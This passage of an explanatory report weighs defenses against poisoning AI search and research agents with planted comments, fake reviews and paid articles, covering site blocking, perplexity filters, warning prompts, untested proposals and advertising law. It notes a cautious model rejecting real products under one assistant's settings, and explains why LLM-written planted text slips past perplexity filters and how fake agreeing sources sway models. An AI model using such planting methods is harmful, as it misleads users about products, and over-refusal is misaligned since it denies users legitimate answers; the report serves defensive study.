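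One part of the policy covers pages that outsiders place on a respected site to benefit from its ranking. It exempts press-release services and sites designed for user-generated content, including forums and comment sections, though the other spam rules still apply to them. Google may take manual action against offending pages, but that action doesn't affect results in the European Economic Area, where Google may instead rank the part of the site containing those pages separately. This could be nearly as effective, because the pages would no longer benefit from the site's reputation.

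Google enforces the policy with automated systems and some human review. It finished rolling out a spam update in June 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable. The paid network was still reaching Google's AI Overviews in October. On questions that the network targets, *GEOHunter* attributed 2% of the pages cited in the Overviews to the network's accounts. Without a figure from before May, it's unclear whether enforcement had reduced the problem.

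The policy depends partly on why someone made a page, which a filter can't observe directly. In a guide for site owners, Google (2026) recommends unique, valuable content and says SEO best practices still matter for its AI features. An honest supplement company and the Ulvexa seller could both follow that advice and produce pages that look much the same.

Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the ten companies whose AI tools they tested. Six, including Google, OpenAI and Perplexity, acknowledged the report and said they would consider it in future product work, which does not commit them to any change. OpenAI did remove from its search index the fake shops that Ask Silver had found, but removing sites after a complaint doesn't stop a fraudster from opening new ones.

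Slow indexing of new sites also partly protects AI search, although Guerra's team avoided the delay by submitting pages to Google for free. Longer delays would mostly hurt honest newcomers and people reporting breaking news, because an attacker selling supplements can usually wait.

### Blocking user-generated content

An AI company can avoid planted comments by excluding the sites that carry them from its searches. Zhang and colleagues ran Co-STORM on their 176 questions with and without eight sites: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora.

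| Average per question | All sites | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words in the report | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The researchers say blocking makes reports worse, even though these figures show almost no loss in quality. They think their measures miss much of what is lost. A language model scored each report for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and such scores mainly reflect how well the agent's own model writes. A report on brunch in Detroit could lose every tip from local residents and still score well. The objection is reasonable, but it leaves open how much quality is lost. Asking people with real questions which version they found more useful would help answer that.

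The loss from blocking pages may also differ between agents. Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the blocked pages, and an agent that did might lose less. OmniThink might lose more than Co-STORM because it reads fewer pages to begin with.

Blocking these sites would close a seller's route to people who have never heard of a product. It wouldn't protect someone who asks about Ulvexa by name, since the seller can answer that question on a cheap website. A fixed blocklist would also miss smaller forums and other sites where anyone can post.

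### Screening and comparing text

A less drastic option is to have a language model check search results for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues estimated that checking only results from the eight sites would add 7% to 11% to the number of times an agent calls a model, and checking every result would add 33% to 61%. They didn't measure how much planted text this would catch. A model checking a fake restaurant tip has as little evidence to go on as a human moderator does.

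A small classifier trained for the job would be cheaper to run. But developers would need labeled examples of planted and genuine posts, which the team says don't exist, and attackers would keep changing their methods.

The team tested filters based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds the words in a text. Such filters can catch attacks that use computer-optimized gibberish, because its perplexity is very high. In this test, GPT-4o-mini wrote the planted text, and the 300 snippets containing it had an average perplexity of 3.29, lower than the 3.51 average for 300 genuine snippets of similar length. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore tend to keep the planted snippets and discard real ones.

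Reversing the filter, so that it removes unusually smooth text, would work only a little better than guessing. Given one planted and one genuine snippet, the three methods tested would pick out the planted one 62% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the perplexity scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff that caught half of the planted snippets would also discard about 31% of the genuine ones. If one snippet in every 100 were planted, the filter would discard about 60 genuine snippets for each planted one it caught.

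To see whether manipulated reports look unusual, the team also compared each one with the report that the same agent wrote for the same question without the planted text. For Co-STORM, the average similarity was 0.86 out of 1, while clean reports on different questions about the same topic averaged 0.72. The other two agents showed the same pattern, so a manipulated report doesn't stand out from others on its topic.

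This test is less conclusive than it seems, because two reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions, whether or not one is manipulated. A fairer baseline would be the similarity between two clean runs of the same question. An overall similarity score is also a crude way to find one added name.

The team didn't test a check for products that only one source recommends. Such a check might have caught Sol Azteca, the invented restaurant in Austin, but it could also exclude a real restaurant that opened last month.

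### Telling the model to be careful

Chen and colleagues tested instructions that warned the model to examine its sources, check claims against each other and watch for hidden commands. They based the warning on guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks. The table shows how often three models endorsed the attacker's target without the warning, with it, and inside the AI assistant OpenClaw with its usual settings.

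| Model | No defense | Warning | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

An attacker would need almost three times as many attempts on MiniMax, and about 28% more on Gemini, to get as many endorsements as before the warning. Gemini's endorsements fell from 83 in 264 runs to 65, a drop small enough that chance could explain much of it.

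A warning is easy to add, but it can make answers worse. In tests by Bi and colleagues, cautious instructions made all ten models' answers somewhat less useful. A model that is already cautious may reject real products, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with OpenClaw.

OpenClaw's settings helped two of the models but not Gemini, where the rise in successful forged-authority attacks outweighed a smaller fall in the others.

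Chen and colleagues argue that warnings address the wrong problem, because a fake review contains no command for a model to refuse. They think defenses need to check where evidence comes from and whether sources that agree are independent.

### Proposals without a test

None of the three studies that propose the following defenses tested them. The last column is partly inference.

| Proposal | Source | Possible weakness |
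|---|---|---|
| Limit how much of an answer can rely on one site | Liu and colleagues | Some narrow questions have only one good specialist site |
| Give less weight to very new posts, and look for sudden bursts of them | Liu and colleagues | Breaking news also arrives in bursts |
| Treat near-identical pages as one source | *GEOHunter* | Many paid articles have no near-identical copy |
| Consider the history of the account as well as the site's reputation | *GEOHunter* | Attackers can rent established accounts |
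| Check whether agreeing sources are independent and where a chain of citations began | Chen and colleagues | Web pages rarely reveal who paid for them |
| Tell users when citations are unusually new or come mostly from sites open to anyone | Liu and colleagues | Users may ignore the notice |

Checking whether sources are independent looks like the most promising defense, because agreement between fake sources was so effective in Chen's experiments. But it would do little for a parent asking about Ulvexa if the seller had published only one page, since there would be no false agreement to detect. The AI tool would then need to report that it had found no independent evidence.

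### Several weak defenses together

Weak defenses can be effective in combination because planted content has to pass all of them. Suppose moderators delete half of the attacker's posts, the search engine filters out half of the rest, and a warning reduces endorsements by 22%, as it did on Gemini. The attacker would keep 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.78, or about 20%, of the original endorsements. Matching the original number would take about five times as many attempts, so a $30 attack would cost around $150.

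Both figures of one half are invented. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the calculation assumes that each defense catches different posts, but a comment that gets past a moderator is also more likely to get past a filter and a language model. Even $150 is a small expense for someone selling a fake supplement. The extra time might matter more, especially if the attacker also has to replace accounts that took months to build.

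### Advertising law

China has used its advertising law and a government campaign against this trade. The Advertising Law requires advertisements to be identifiable, and a guide from August 2024 applies that rule to unlabeled online posts that promote goods or services. On April 30, 2026, after the CCTV broadcast about the invented wristband, the country's internet regulator began a campaign against the misuse of AI applications. Its September 2 bulletin described malicious GEO marketing as a form of AI data poisoning.

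These measures may have changed what the paid network published, but they didn't close it. In October the *GEOHunter* team asked AI tools which GEO services were good, and 21 of 25 answers named at least one that advertised through the network. Advertising there doesn't prove that a service broke the law, and the bulletin that named GEO marketing was less than two months old at the time. *GEOHunter* notes that officials have so far acted against individual vendors and articles, and recommends targeting agencies and their pools of accounts, since almost 200 accounts can promote a single client.

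Western consumer law also covers much of this conduct, whether or not AI is involved. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from writing, buying or selling fake consumer reviews and testimonials. It also bans a company from presenting a site it controls as an independent reviewer of its own products. EU law prohibits traders from posing as consumers and from paying for editorial coverage without disclosing it, and has explicitly banned fake reviews since 2022. A British law passed in 2024 bans fake reviews and lets the competition regulator fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

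The Ulvexa seller would probably break all of these rules by posing as a parent whose child had benefited from the supplement. Some paid articles have hardly any human readers, but that seems a weak defense against a claim of misleading consumers if the purpose was to reach them through an AI tool.

The law is most likely to deter companies with a reputation and assets to lose. Paid articles have to name the product they promote, which gives investigators a place to start even when the accounts are anonymous. But the company may not know what methods its marketing agency uses, and a rival could have placed the articles to get it into trouble. Fraudsters who run fake support lines are already committing a crime and may live in another country, so an extra rule about reviews does little to deter them. Consumer law generally doesn't cover a private person who spreads a false claim about a local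 candidate.

Making AI companies liable for their answers would remove the need to find the attacker. A German court has ruled that Google can be liable for what its AI Overviews show, according to 404 Media. Liability would give companies a stronger reason to pay for screening, but it could make them reluctant to answer questions about small businesses and new products, where false claims are hardest to check.
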